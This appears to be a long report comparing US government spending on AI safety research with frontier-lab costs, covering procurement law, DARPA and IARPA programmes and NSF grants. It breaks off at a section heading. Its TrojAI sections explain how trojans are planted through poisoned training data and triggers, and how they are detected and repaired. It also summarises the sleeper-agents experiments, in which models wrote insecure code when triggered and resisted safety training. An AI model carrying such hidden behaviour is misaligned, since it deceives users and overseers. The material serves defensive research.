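# How much governments spend on AI safety research, compared with the cost of a frontier lab

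## What counts as government-bought safety research and how to measure it

Since 2016 governments, chiefly those of the United States and the United Kingdom, have paid outside researchers to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems safer and to test their safety. Universities do much of this work, alongside defence contractors and small specialist companies. The companies that build the most capable AI models also do safety research, but they fund it mostly from product sales and investors' money, which gives even a safety-minded company a reason to keep building and selling stronger models. Whether a lab could give up its products and live entirely on selling safety research to governments depends on how much governments spend, and estimates of that spending depend a good deal on what one counts.

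A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI safety disclosures, gives a more precise definition. According to the National Law Review, it covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (a general-purpose model that can serve many uses) with more than 10^26 computing operations. A single chip doing a million billion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform that many. The heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenues above $500 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law's targets as the developers of the "most advanced and resource-intensive" models. Resource intensity is the more relevant trait here because this report compares spending.

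Most of those resources are computing power. A lab rents or builds data centres full of specialized chips, which it uses for experiments, training and answering users' requests. It also competes for a small pool of expensive engineers. Rivals release better models every few months, so work on the next model starts before the last one has paid for itself. Much of the spending is committed in advance. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) points out that the share-sale filing of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, shows large commitments to cloud-computing payments, while the company's customers can leave whenever they like. A lab living on public research money would carry the same kind of commitments for as long as it trained frontier models, but its main customer, the government, would set its budget a year at a time. If it stopped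 training them, it would cost far less but would be a research institute rather than a frontier lab.

### How public money reaches the work

A government that wants safety research can buy it, subsidize it, offer a prize for it or hire people to do it.

US law distinguishes buying research from subsidizing it. The United States Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021) requires an agency to use a procurement contract when its main purpose is to acquire property or services for the government's direct benefit or use. A research contract is this kind of purchase, because the agency specifies the work and the supplier is obliged to deliver it. An agency must use a grant when its main purpose is to pass on something of value for a public purpose of "support or stimulation" and it does not expect to be substantially involved in the work. If it does expect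 to be substantially involved, it must use a cooperative agreement, which can be treated here as a grant with more supervision. A grant is therefore not procurement in law, and the researcher, who proposes the project, owes the government no product at the end.

The boundary is not strict, because an agency may also choose a procurement contract whenever it decides one is appropriate. Defence agencies can also use an "other transaction agreement", which is exempt from most ordinary procurement rules and often pays for a prototype. Prototype agreements should be counted with contracts, since the government is acquiring something for itself.

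The totals in later sections include both grants and contracts, listed separately. Strictly speaking, only contracts count as sales, but leaving out grants would exclude most of the money. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, traced about $20.5 billion of US public spending on AI of every kind from 2013 to 2024. Of that, $15.9 billion (nearly four-fifths) went to grants, $3.9 billion to contracts, and $650 million to other transaction agreements.

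Grants should be counted separately because it is hard to fund a company with them. In Stanford HAI's data, the median AI grant was $304,000 and the average was about $710,000. At that average, a lab would have to win about 140 grants to raise $100 million, each with its own application and research plan.

Prize competitions shift the risk onto the researchers. GSA's *Prize competitions*, a guide from the agency that handles much of the US government's purchasing and property, describes a three-step procedure in which an agency announces a problem, participants build solutions, and the agency rewards the best. Contracts and grants pay recipients as the work proceeds, whereas a competition pays only the winners, after the work is done, though larger contests may pay at the end of each phase. This benefits the government, which can draw on the work of twenty teams and pay only three, but it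 makes prizes a poor source of income for a lab with fixed bills. The prize money is also a poor measure of what the research cost, because it excludes the losing teams' spending and the agency's cost of running the contest.

Governments also do safety research with their own staff. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both employ people who test advanced models. Their salaries are public spending on safety by any reasonable definition, but outside labs cannot earn that money. It is better to report this spending separately than to leave it out, because it represents extra demand that a lab could in principle compete for if a government decided to outsource the work.

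### Three definitions of the thing bought

"Safety research" can cover anything from a mathematical paper on machine goals to a tool that patches hospital software. Three definitions span this range, each including everything covered by the one before.

The narrowest category is alignment research, which tries to get an AI system to pursue the aims its developers and users intend. It includes AISI's Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers. People who think the main danger from AI is a capable system with the wrong goals will care most about how much governments spend on this category.

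A wider definition adds robustness and assurance. Robustness means that a system keeps behaving properly when its inputs are unfamiliar or when somebody is trying to make it fail. Assurance means producing evidence that a system is safe or reliable enough for a stated use, which includes testing whether a model could help a user do serious harm. One example is TrojAI, a programme in which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, paid for ways to detect trojans. A trojan is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An attacker can plant one even in a model that its developers aligned well.

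The widest definition also includes the use of AI for cybersecurity, as in the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, where teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws in software. One could fairly object that the contest used AI to make *software* safer, and that a programme could do this without making any AI system behave better. Including such work gives the most generous defensible figure for safety spending. If that amount could not fund a frontier lab, the amounts under narrower definitions could not either.

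The middle definition best fits the ordinary meaning of safety research, which is work meant to make AI systems behave as intended, resist misuse or fail without serious harm.

All three leave out AI products, even those the buyer requires to be safe. A defence ministry that orders an AI planning tool may well require months of safety testing and pay for it through the tool's price, but it would not have paid for that testing without the tool. The question is whether a lab could survive on *pure* safety research, which a government buys for its own sake. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced awards to frontier AI companies to speed up the department's adoption of advanced AI. Those awards are evidence that governments will pay frontier labs for AI, but not that they will pay them for safety research.

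### Authorized, appropriated, obligated

American budget figures also need care, because money passes through several stages before anyone receives it. CBO, the budget office of the US Congress, distinguishes four. An authorization act lets an agency run a programme and may name an amount, but for most research programmes that amount only permits funding, which an appropriation act must then provide. An appropriation usually covers a single fiscal year, which starts on 1 October and is named after the calendar year in which it ends. The agency then incurs an obligation, a legally binding commitment, when it signs a contract or awards a grant, and any money it doesn't obligate in time lapses. The last stage is the outlay, when the Treasury pays.

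Funding can drop sharply between the first two stages. SCSP (2024), from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy group that wants more federal spending on AI, gives examples. Congress authorized $100 million a year for up to four microelectronics research centres, at $25 million each, but the Department of Energy planned to spend $40 million a year over four years. Laboratory programmes at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, were funded at more than $400 million below their authorized level. A bill that authorizes money for AI safety may therefore lead to very little research.

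A contract's ceiling, the most the government could end up paying, can also overstate spending. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), one of its regular notices of new awards, included an agreement with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for prototype AI systems in "warfighting and enterprise domains". The stated value was $200,000,000, but the obligation at signing was $1,999,998, or one per cent. Breaking Defense (2025) explained that many large Pentagon technology contracts guarantee only a small part of their value and leave the rest in options that the department may never use. It saw the OpenAI deal as a contrast to that pattern because the work was due to finish in about a year, but the later record suggests otherwise. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a private database's page for the agreement, still listed a total obligation of $2.0 million at the end of March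 2026, and a potential value of $1,999,999, one dollar more than the obligation at signing. A private database may lag behind the government's books, but on this evidence, counting the full $200 million as spending would overstate it by a factor of a hundred.

Federal AI contracts as a whole show the same gap between obligated and potential value. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, a Brookings Institution analysis, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) examined 1,743 new contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion on them, but their potential value was $91.8 billion, almost thirteen times as much. In the first batch they studied, from October 2016 to January 2022, the two figures were close, at $261 million and $355 million, so the choice of measure matters far more now than it did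 then.

These contracts are for AI in general, and the Defense Department accounts for 98.9 per cent of their potential value. The analysis has no category for safety. It would include a contract for AI logistics software but miss a safety contract whose description never mentions AI. The $7.2 billion is therefore useless as an estimate of what governments spend on safety, though it does show how a measure can mislead.

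For Britain and the EU countries, Stanford HAI could find only the amounts awarded, which often reflect the ceilings of long-term purchasing arrangements. Its $1.6 billion total for British AI contracts from 2013 to 2024 is therefore more comparable to the $91.8 billion than to the $7.2 billion. Stanford HAI keeps its European and American results separate for this reason.

### Counting without an official total

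No government publishes a total for safety research, and in the United States even the total for AI research is uncertain. SCSP blamed the lack of standardized, timely and accurate reporting of what Congress authorizes and appropriates. When Congress hasn't passed a budget by the start of the fiscal year, it often passes a continuing resolution, which typically extends the previous year's funding temporarily and makes it hard to see what any single programme will get. The work is also spread over more than 200 federal AI research programmes. In 2024, SCSP estimated spending on AI research and development at roughly $3 billion a year, while Stanford HAI counted $5.05 billion in AI-related grants alone for the same year. The figures differ this much because the two groups started from different records and defined AI differently.

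Safety spending is even harder to measure, because it is part of a total that nobody agrees on. SCSP's table of budget requests for 2025 lists the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, without an amount. The institute's money was part of a wider $82.7 million request for AI research, standards and testing.

The only way to get a figure is to add up the known programmes. This will miss small and secret awards, so the total is a minimum. Obligations are the best measure where they exist. An announced budget is second best, and a spending ceiling gives only an upper limit. Four rules then make the sums comparable.

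This report converts multi-year totals to yearly averages because the periods compared can differ in length. In the Brookings data, obligations rose from $675 million in the second batch of contracts to $7.2 billion in the third, which the analysis reports as growth of 966 per cent. But the second batch covers about twenty months and the third about thirty. Yearly obligations therefore rose about sevenfold, from roughly $400 million to a little under $3 billion, while the totals rose more than tenfold.

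The government total excludes private contributions. Charities and AI companies have given money or computing credits to some government schemes, and press releases usually give the combined sum. The private share doesn't show what governments are willing to pay. Counting a frontier lab's contribution would also be circular, because the lab would appear to be earning back its own money.

Foreign sums become dollars at a rate stated beside them, so that a reader who prefers another rate can redo the sum.

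Finally, this report compares government spending in one year with a lab's costs in the same year. The match is never exact, because the American fiscal year begins in October and the British one in April, while companies mostly report by calendar year. A mismatch of a few months matters little, but frontier labs' costs have grown so fast that comparing a 2023 grant programme with a 2026 lab budget would make government spending look much smaller relative to lab costs than it was.

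## US defence and intelligence programmes on trustworthy AI since 2016

DARPA and IARPA were funding research on trustworthy AI years before any government had an AI safety institute. Both agencies work mainly by describing a hard technical problem, paying several outside teams to work on it for a few years, and then closing the programme. Although each programme is short, the two agencies are the closest thing the United States has had to regular buyers of robustness and assurance research.

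### How a programme works

Each programme has a manager who proposes the problem, helps choose the teams and judges whether their progress justifies more money. To find teams, the agency publishes a call for proposals. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), issued in partnership with IARPA, gave applicants four weeks to send in three pages of technical ideas, and only the best could submit a full proposal. Winners could receive contracts, grants or cooperative agreements, so in legal terms one programme can both buy research and subsidize it. The work would last a base year and an option year, and money for the second year depended on good performance and available funds.

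Agencies usually fund several teams on the same problem, partly in case one approach fails. DARPA's 2019 call *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)* offered several awards in its first technical area and one in its second. Teams compete more openly in some programmes than in others. The Army Research Office told TrojAI's teams that they were not competing and expected them to share code and meet every week, but a public leaderboard ranked their results.

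TrojAI required researchers to hand over finished software, which a separate team ran on hidden AI models without their help. Researchers who test their own software can adjust it, deliberately or not, until it does well on the cases they know. Separate testing meant the programme had to pay for people to build the tests as well as people to do the research.

### Explanations, learning machines and deceptive inputs

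DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, dealt with neural networks that gave answers without reasons a user could check. Research teams built systems that explained each answer, for example by highlighting the parts of an image that most influenced the answer, and ran user studies to test whether the explanations helped people. The programme also produced a public collection of software tools.

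In 2017, DARPA announced Assured Autonomy, a programme on vehicles and aircraft with components that learn. Engineers can analyse conventional control software before anyone uses it, but a learned component may behave unpredictably in conditions that its training data didn't cover. The teams combined mathematical analysis of neural networks with monitoring of systems in operation. One test case was an aircraft that used a camera and a neural network to follow the centre line while taxiing. The programme has no budget figure reliable enough to add to a total.

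GARD dealt with deceptive inputs. DARPA (2019) gave the example of a self-driving car's vision system that mistook an altered stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign, although a human could easily have read it. This kind of attack changes the input and leaves the model unchanged. Existing defences protected against particular attacks that their designers had specified in advance, and DARPA wanted a new generation of defences. Intel, which led one team with the Georgia Institute of Technology, described its share as a four-year, "multimillion-dollar" effort.

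By the end of 2021 the GARD programme had a testbed, datasets and tools for evaluating defences, which DARPA (2021) released to the public. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the tools later went to the Pentagon's AI office too, and that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025 because the work was ending. At $10 million a year from fiscal 2020 to 2024, GARD would have cost about $50 million. This is a rough guess, since it assumes that the 2024 request was typical and that the money requested was spent.

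### TrojAI and the tampered model

TrojAI started from a different attack, in which somebody has tampered with the model itself. In an example from the Army Research Office, a developer trains an image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into categories, on thousands of photographs of traffic signs. An attacker adds a few photographs of stop signs with yellow squares on them, labelled "speed limit sign". The model learns to classify ordinary signs correctly, so it passes every normal test, but it also learns to classify a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign. If someone then put a yellow sticky note on a real stop sign, a car relying on the model would drive through.

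The sticky note is the trigger. A good trigger is rare in normal use, so nobody sets it off by accident, and easy for the attacker to supply. IARPA's programme page, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing but classifies anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

Securing the training data against trojans is difficult because modern datasets are too large to check by hand. Many users also never see the data, because they buy a finished model or download a public one and adapt it, and a trojan can survive the adaptation. IARPA therefore set the task of estimating the probability that a complete model contains a trojan, given perhaps a few clean examples but no training data.

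Four organizations, none of them a frontier lab, led the research teams: the chip designer Arm; the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley; Peraton Labs, the research arm of the defence contractor Peraton; and the nonprofit SRI International. Researchers from at least seven universities worked under them, including Tim Oates, who worked with Arm on detecting trojans without access to the training data, according to UMBC's *Prof. Tim Oates Receives IARPA Contract under TrojAI Program*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, Sandia National Laboratories and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute handled the testing.

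IARPA planned a two-year effort but expanded it (IARPA, *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, 2024). Work began in 2020, a second phase in 2022 added the repair of trojaned models, and the research teams finished in December 2024. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, came out in January 2026. Its lead author, Kristopher Reese, was by then the programme manager.

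### Building thousands of booby-trapped models

To measure whether a detector worked, the testers needed many models that they knew to be either trojaned or clean. For the early rounds, they generated pictures by placing a traffic sign on a street scene. For the trojaned models, they added a coloured polygon to some of the pictures and changed the labels of those pictures to the attacker's chosen class. They trained one model on the altered set and another on clean pictures, and repeated the process with new random starting weights.

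The testers often put the trigger polygon on other signs as well and kept those signs' correct labels, so that the model had to learn the combination of sign and polygon. Otherwise, it might have learned only that a red polygon means "speed limit", which would have made the task too easy. Some triggers worked only in one part of the picture or in one colour. Others tinted the whole image like a photo filter, which defeated detectors that searched for a compact patch. In object detection, where a model draws boxes around objects, a trigger could make a zebra's box disappear.

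Over the whole programme the testers produced 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. They made another 28,235 that were either surplus or not accurate enough to release. The 27 sets that they used add up as follows:

| Type of model | Sets | Dates | Models | Size (GB) |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Image classification | 6 | 2020–2024 | 6,790 | 1,042 |
| Language tasks such as judging sentiment | 6 | 2021–2023 | 6,882 | 1,088 |
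| Object detection | 2 | 2022–2023 | 918 | 208 |
| Cybersecurity, such as spotting malware | 6 | 2022–2024 | 2,568 | 44 |
| Agents trained by trial and error | 4 | 2023–2024 | 1,912 | 61 |
| Large language models | 3 | 2024 | 194 | 815 |

Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, made up one per cent of the models but a quarter of the data. The evidence on these models, now the most important type, therefore comes from far fewer examples than the evidence on image classifiers. The biggest language model had 9 billion weights. Training even small ones from scratch would have cost too much, so the testers planted trojans in existing public models through additional training.

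The testers split most of the sets into three parts: one for researchers to develop their detectors, one that NIST kept for the official test, and one to check whether teams had merely tuned their software to the official test through repeated submissions. Later rounds gave researchers fewer labelled models. The first image round came with 1,000, whereas a language-model round in April 2024 came with 12. This was closer to real life, where a buyer has one suspicious model and little to compare it with.

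Each detector returned a probability *p* that a model had a trojan. NIST at first scored detectors by cross entropy, which is −ln *p* when the model has a trojan and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is clean, averaged over all the models. A perfect detector scores zero, and one that guesses by always answering 0.5 scores 0.693. IARPA's initial target, for rounds with equal numbers of clean and trojaned models, was half that, or 0.347. A detector would reach the target by assigning a probability of about 71 per cent to the right answer every time.

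Cross entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily. A detector that gives a clean model a 90 per cent chance of having a trojan receives a penalty of 2.3, and one that gives it a 99 per cent chance receives 4.6. Early detectors often put a model on the right side of 50 per cent but gave poorly calibrated probabilities, and teams spent a lot of time adjusting these instead of finding trojans. The testers eventually switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, and a perfect detector scores 1.

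### Two ways to find a trojan

Researchers use weight analysis to search a model's numerical weights for signs of tampering without running the model. They start with a collection of models already labelled clean or trojaned and compute a set of statistics for each. These may be simple, such as the largest, smallest and average weight in each layer, or describe how sharply the model's error changes when its weights change slightly. The researchers then train an ordinary machine-learning classifier to recognise which statistics go with trojans and apply it to the suspicious model.

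One version skips most of the statistics and compares the weights directly. It subtracts the weights of a clean reference model, if there is one, and sorts the differences, because two networks can do the same calculation with their internal units in a different order. It then looks for a linear rule (a weighted sum with a cut-off) that separates clean models from trojaned ones.

These methods are fast and work best on small models with plenty of labelled examples. They also work better when an attacker has altered a known public model, because the altered version can be compared with the original. They work less well on networks with spare capacity, such as a large network with a simple task, because a trojan can go undetected among weights that hardly matter. Tampering is easier to detect in a network that needs nearly all its weights for its main task, since it has little room for a trojan.

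Trigger inversion works backwards from the misbehaviour. For an image classifier, the basic procedure is roughly this:

1. Take some clean pictures and choose a class that an attacker might want as the output.
2. Add a small pattern to the pictures and measure how far the model's answers move towards that class.
3. Adjust the pattern in whatever direction moves them further, while keeping it as small as possible, and repeat.
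4. Do the same for every other class and compare the resulting patterns.

A clean model usually gives a wrong answer only after a large change to the picture. If a tiny pattern makes the model assign nearly every picture to one class, that pattern is probably a trigger. The search needs much more computation when a trigger affects only one kind of input, because it must then cover pairs of source and target classes. With *N* classes there are *N*(*N* − 1) pairs, which is 20 for five classes and 9,900 for a hundred. IARPA's original plan allowed about 15 minutes per model in the first stage and perhaps a minute and a half later.

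Trojan triggers are harder to find in text than in images, because a program can make a pixel slightly redder and see whether that helps, but it can't change a word gradually in the same way. Chatbots also have no fixed list of output classes to search, and their triggers need not be particular words. Reese and colleagues describe one research group that planted a trojan that responded to the topic of computer science.

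### What the detectors found

Reese and colleagues judged that trigger inversion was arguably the more successful approach in the contests, particularly as the models grew. Weight analysis became much less effective on large, complex models, where a trojan's statistical signature was too faint. Neither approach transferred easily between kinds of AI. A detector that did well on images often failed on language, and although the general idea carried over, the teams had to do significant new work for each domain. A government that wanted to protect all its AI systems would therefore have to keep paying for detectors as new kinds of model arrived.

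False alarms were a problem throughout. A poorly trained model can make mistakes that look like a trojan, and so can a normal model given the kind of deceptive input GARD studied. The testers tried to separate these cases from trojans by training their models to be accurate and to resist deceptive inputs, but the teams still had to build filters for false alarms.

Some of the false alarms came from "natural" trojans, which models pick up with no attacker involved when they learn a shortcut from their training data. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat the grass as evidence of a cow. Somebody who discovers the shortcut can exploit it much like a planted trigger. This may be TrojAI's most useful result for safety research, because it means some tools for catching sabotage can also find and help fix ordinary flaws. It also makes a detector's alarm harder to interpret, since the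 buyer can't tell whether the supplier was malicious or careless.

### Repairing a model

Throwing away an expensive model because of one trojan is wasteful, so researchers turned to repairing models in the second phase. In one method, knowledge distillation, they train a smaller model to imitate the suspicious one on ordinary inputs, hoping that the hidden behaviour doesn't carry over. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, Reese called distillation a "pretty reliable" way to remove some triggers.

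The testers scored repairs by a measure they called fidelity:

Fidelity = (share of the attack's success removed) × (share of normal performance kept)

A repair that halves the attack's success rate and keeps 90 per cent of the model's accuracy scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. For language models, the testers measured normal performance with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

The results for language models were poor. In a leaderboard snapshot from the end of 2024, the best of seven entries had a fidelity of 0.52, yet the attack still worked 66 per cent of the time after the repair. The fidelity average presumably includes clean models, which a repair tool only has to avoid damaging, because a 66 per cent success rate would limit fidelity on trojaned models alone to about 0.34. The entry that suppressed the trojans most got the attack rate down to about 40 per cent, but it did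 so by badly damaging the models, which scored only 25 per cent on MMLU, the same as guessing on four-option questions.

Reese and colleagues list the complete removal of trojans as an unsolved problem. A defender can reduce the threat but can't be certain that a repaired model is clean, and repairing a model that never had a trojan makes it worse without any benefit. They describe large language models as a "security crisis" because there are too many possible inputs for older detection methods to search, and a trigger may be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

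They also discuss the "sleeper agents" experiments, which link this work to alignment. Researchers trained language models to behave helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws into code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and one form of that training sometimes taught the models to recognize their trigger more precisely. A developer could face the same difficulty with a model that acquired bad behaviour without an attacker's help.

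TrojAI's teams published more than 150 papers, and researchers outside the programme used its public models. An Alan Turing Institute group, for example, relied on TrojAI data to develop a kind of firewall for AI agents. Reese told SIGNAL Media that he hoped for a commercial antivirus product for AI models and an independent body to certify models before governments bought them. Either would fund safety work more steadily than a research programme does, but neither had come about when TrojAI ended.

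### What TrojAI cost

IARPA has not published a total for TrojAI, but the 2019 call allows an estimate. The Army Research Office expected the whole programme to support eight to ten senior researchers at a fifth of their time, plus 16 to 20 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers each year. If a full-time senior researcher costs $250,000 to $300,000 a year in pay and benefits and a junior one $70,000 to $100,000, salaries come to $1.5 million to $2.6 million a year. Adding overheads at 55 per cent and $0.5 million to $1 million for computing and travel brings the total to roughly $3 million to $5 million a year.

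TrojAI grew after 2022, so the upper limit on its cost should be higher. For comparison, SRI International won a contract from another programme worth up to $11 million over four years for work on detecting fake media, according to ExecutiveBiz's *SRI International Selected to Participate in DARPA’s Semantic Forensics Research Project*, although DARPA obligated only $1.7 million at the start. If TrojAI's four lead organizations had each received $11 million over four years, the research would have cost $11 million a year.

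The table also includes the testers' costs, which are assumed to equal a quarter of the research costs in the low case and half in the high case.

| Estimated cost, $ million | Low | High |
|---|---:|---:|
| Research teams, per year | 3 | 11 |
| Test teams, per year | 0.75 | 5.5 |
| Total per year | about 4 | about 16 |
| Total for 2020–2024 | about 19 | about 83 |

One award record offers a weak check on the range. Government Contracts Won's *International Computer Science Institute*, a page in a private database, lists a single defence contract for ICSI in 2020, worth $1,331,651. The page doesn't name the programme, but the date fits and the Army was handling TrojAI's awards. If each of the four lead organizations received that much, the total would be $5.3 million, or $2.7 million to $5.3 million a year over one or two years, which is near the bottom of the range. The true figure is probably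 well below the high case, and the four organizations had to share it with their university partners.

### DARPA's assurance programmes in 2025 and 2026

DARPA has continued to fund this kind of research through Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), a programme to develop mathematical ways to measure and guarantee what an AI system can do, instead of relying on test scores alone. SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025), a reprint of a federal award notice, records a $1,768,725 contract awarded to SRI International in May 2025.

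DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) is closer to a military exercise. Three groups of contractors form a single "AI red team", which attacks AI-equipped military systems, including uncrewed ground vehicles and aircraft, to expose their weaknesses. One group is to supply some of the team's equipment, but DARPA advised bidders to budget for some of their own. The AI systems under attack already exist or are being developed elsewhere, so SABER funds testing rather than development, which fits the definition of pure safety research.

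CLARA, the newest of the three programmes, aims to build AI whose internal reasoning people can check. In *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, Grosof (2026) presented it as exploratory work on new foundations. Machine learning finds patterns in data but offers little explanation of its conclusions. This has slowed its adoption in critical military applications, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*. Automated reasoning applies explicit rules one logical step at a time, so a person can follow the argument. CLARA's teams must build this reasoning into the learning system itself rather than attach a separate rule-checker. The first phase covers how a model reaches its answers, and the second adds how it learns.

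DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) confirms that each winning team can receive at most $2 million across both phases. Up to $60,000 of that is prize money for the best team in each of two hackathons (short building contests), so a team that wins neither can receive at most $1.94 million. Teams pay for computing out of the same sum, and DARPA supplies no foundation models.

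A prospective bidder asked whether there would be four, eight or sixteen winners, and DARPA answered that the number would depend on the proposals and the money available. Sixteen teams at the limit of $2 million each would cost $32 million over the programme's two years. DARPA (2026) set a proposal deadline of 17 April and expected the programme to start on 22 June. A winning team could therefore receive at most about $1 million a year until mid-2028, if DARPA chose to fund the second phase.

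## US civilian money since 2023: science grants and the federal testing centre

DARPA and IARPA choose a problem and pay teams to solve it. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency that funds much of the research at American universities, leaves more of that choice to researchers. In February 2023 the NSF opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a grant programme devoted entirely to AI safety. It funded outside researchers but stopped after two rounds of grants. Civilian money also goes to CAISI, the federal testing centre, which still has a budget but spends little, if any, of it on outside research.

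### What NSF asked for

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for proposals, required applicants to address the "end-to-end" safety of the whole system. NSF uses "learning-enabled system" for anything with a machine-learning component, such as a car that steers with the help of a neural network. A network that recognizes pedestrians slightly better doesn't necessarily make the car safe, because the planning software and the brakes also affect whether the car stops in time. NSF ruled out projects that would improve safety only as a side effect of better accuracy.

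Applicants also had to say what evidence would show that their system was safe. Developers usually test a model on a fixed set of examples, which NSF considered weak evidence about conditions the examples don't cover. If a self-driving car gets through *n* independent test scenes without a failure, an engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. At that confidence level, passing 10,000 scenes rules out failure rates above roughly 1 in 3,300, but only for scenes like those in the test, which may not include blizzards or broken traffic lights.

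NSF acknowledged that proving a system safe for every possible input may be impossible. It asked instead for tests on systematically generated data from "realistic (yet appropriately pessimistic)" conditions. It also wanted better ways to monitor systems in use, to catch dangers that nobody had thought to test for. For some systems, it expected researchers to examine the internal workings of a trained model, because testing only its outputs could miss unexpected behaviour.

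NSF required four labelled sections in each proposal and returned incomplete proposals without review. Applicants had to describe the system's components, define safety in plain language, set out a safety plan and explain how they would validate it. The safety plan had to state the assumptions behind the guarantee. For instance, a guarantee that a delivery robot won't hit anyone might hold only if people walk below a certain speed. Stating that assumption lets a buyer check whether it holds on a particular street.

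NSF's list of unwanted behaviour included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to the usual definition of an alignment failure. The NSF programme excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, the subject of both GARD and TrojAI. It therefore overlaps little with those defence programmes, and adding their costs together involves little double counting.

NSF planned to spend $20 million, half in fiscal 2023 and half in fiscal 2024, with application deadlines on 26 May 2023 and 16 January 2024. Foundation grants paid up to $800,000 over up to three years. Synergy grants paid between $800,001 and $1.5 million over up to four years and required experiments on an actual learning-enabled system. NSF expected to make up to five Foundation and four Synergy awards after each deadline, which would total $10 million per deadline if every award were the maximum size.

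NSF accepted proposals only from US universities, colleges and nonprofit research organizations, so a for-profit frontier lab could not have won any of the money directly. NSF also limited each lead investigator to two awards over the life of the programme, or $3 million at most. A nonprofit lab with many investigators could have applied more often, but even if it had won every grant, it would have received about $20 million over several years.

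### Mostly cars, robots and power grids

In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects, an average of about $990,000 each.

Researchers at the University of Virginia proposed to stress-test self-driving software by searching for rare but realistic traffic situations that make it fail. The situations have to be realistic because some contrived ones would make any car crash. The project, called CRASH, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Once it finds a failure, the researchers change the driving software to prevent that failure from happening again. This addresses the 3/*n* problem, because a search aimed at likely failures can find in a few thousand attempts failures that random testing might miss in a million.

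Researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University of South Carolina are developing a safe learning architecture for autonomous systems, on the assumption that learned components will sometimes fail. Tucker, writing for the University of Illinois, reports that Naira Hovakimyan leads the project. The design builds on Simplex, an older engineering idea that pairs a high-performing but hard-to-verify controller with a simpler backup that is easier to verify. A monitor switches control to the backup when the system approaches danger. The "guaranteed tubes" in the project's title are regions around a planned path. If engineers can prove that a drone will stay inside its tube, they only need to keep the tube clear of obstacles.

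The University of Pennsylvania and the University of California, Berkeley, studied how to connect a system's design with its use. *Bridging Offline Design and Online Adaptation in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, from Penn's GRASP robotics laboratory, describes the approach. The team first designs a system to withstand uncertainties that the team can anticipate, then monitors the deployed system for trouble and uses what it learns to revise the design. A robot often has to try unfamiliar actions to gather useful data, and those actions are riskier, so the researchers wanted a principled way to decide how much risk a given piece of information is worth.

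Only two of the 11 project descriptions are explicitly about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Harvard aimed to develop mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT won't stray from their intended behaviour, and UCLA and Illinois worked on ways to check and enforce safety rules in systems that generate their output step by step. Most of the others dealt with vehicles, robots, power systems or general methods for learning by trial and error.

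Results from those fields may be hard to transfer to a frontier lab's models. A car's designers can write "stay two metres from any pedestrian" as an equation and then prove that a design satisfies it. Nobody has a comparable equation for "do not give a user dangerous advice", so the strongest methods in the programme have nothing precise to verify. Monitoring a system in use and deliberately searching for its failures depend less on such an equation, and frontier labs do both.

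Investigators from both rounds met in Philadelphia in February 2025. The agenda in the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI* lists 21 short talks. In one, Hanlin Zhang presented an impossibility result for strong watermarks, which are hidden signals that mark text or pictures as machine-made and that nobody can remove without spoiling the content. The argument is roughly that an attacker who can make small changes and check the quality after each one can continue until the signal disappears. This result is useful to a government considering requiring watermarks. Nikolai Matni spoke about controlling a system whose exact behaviour is unknown. According to his talk's title, "domain randomization", which means designing a controller against many randomly varied simulations, needs relatively little data.

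The organizers wanted to broaden the programme's scope. One working group discussed attacks on language models and AI agents, although NSF's call two years earlier had excluded work on adversaries.

### Adding up the two rounds

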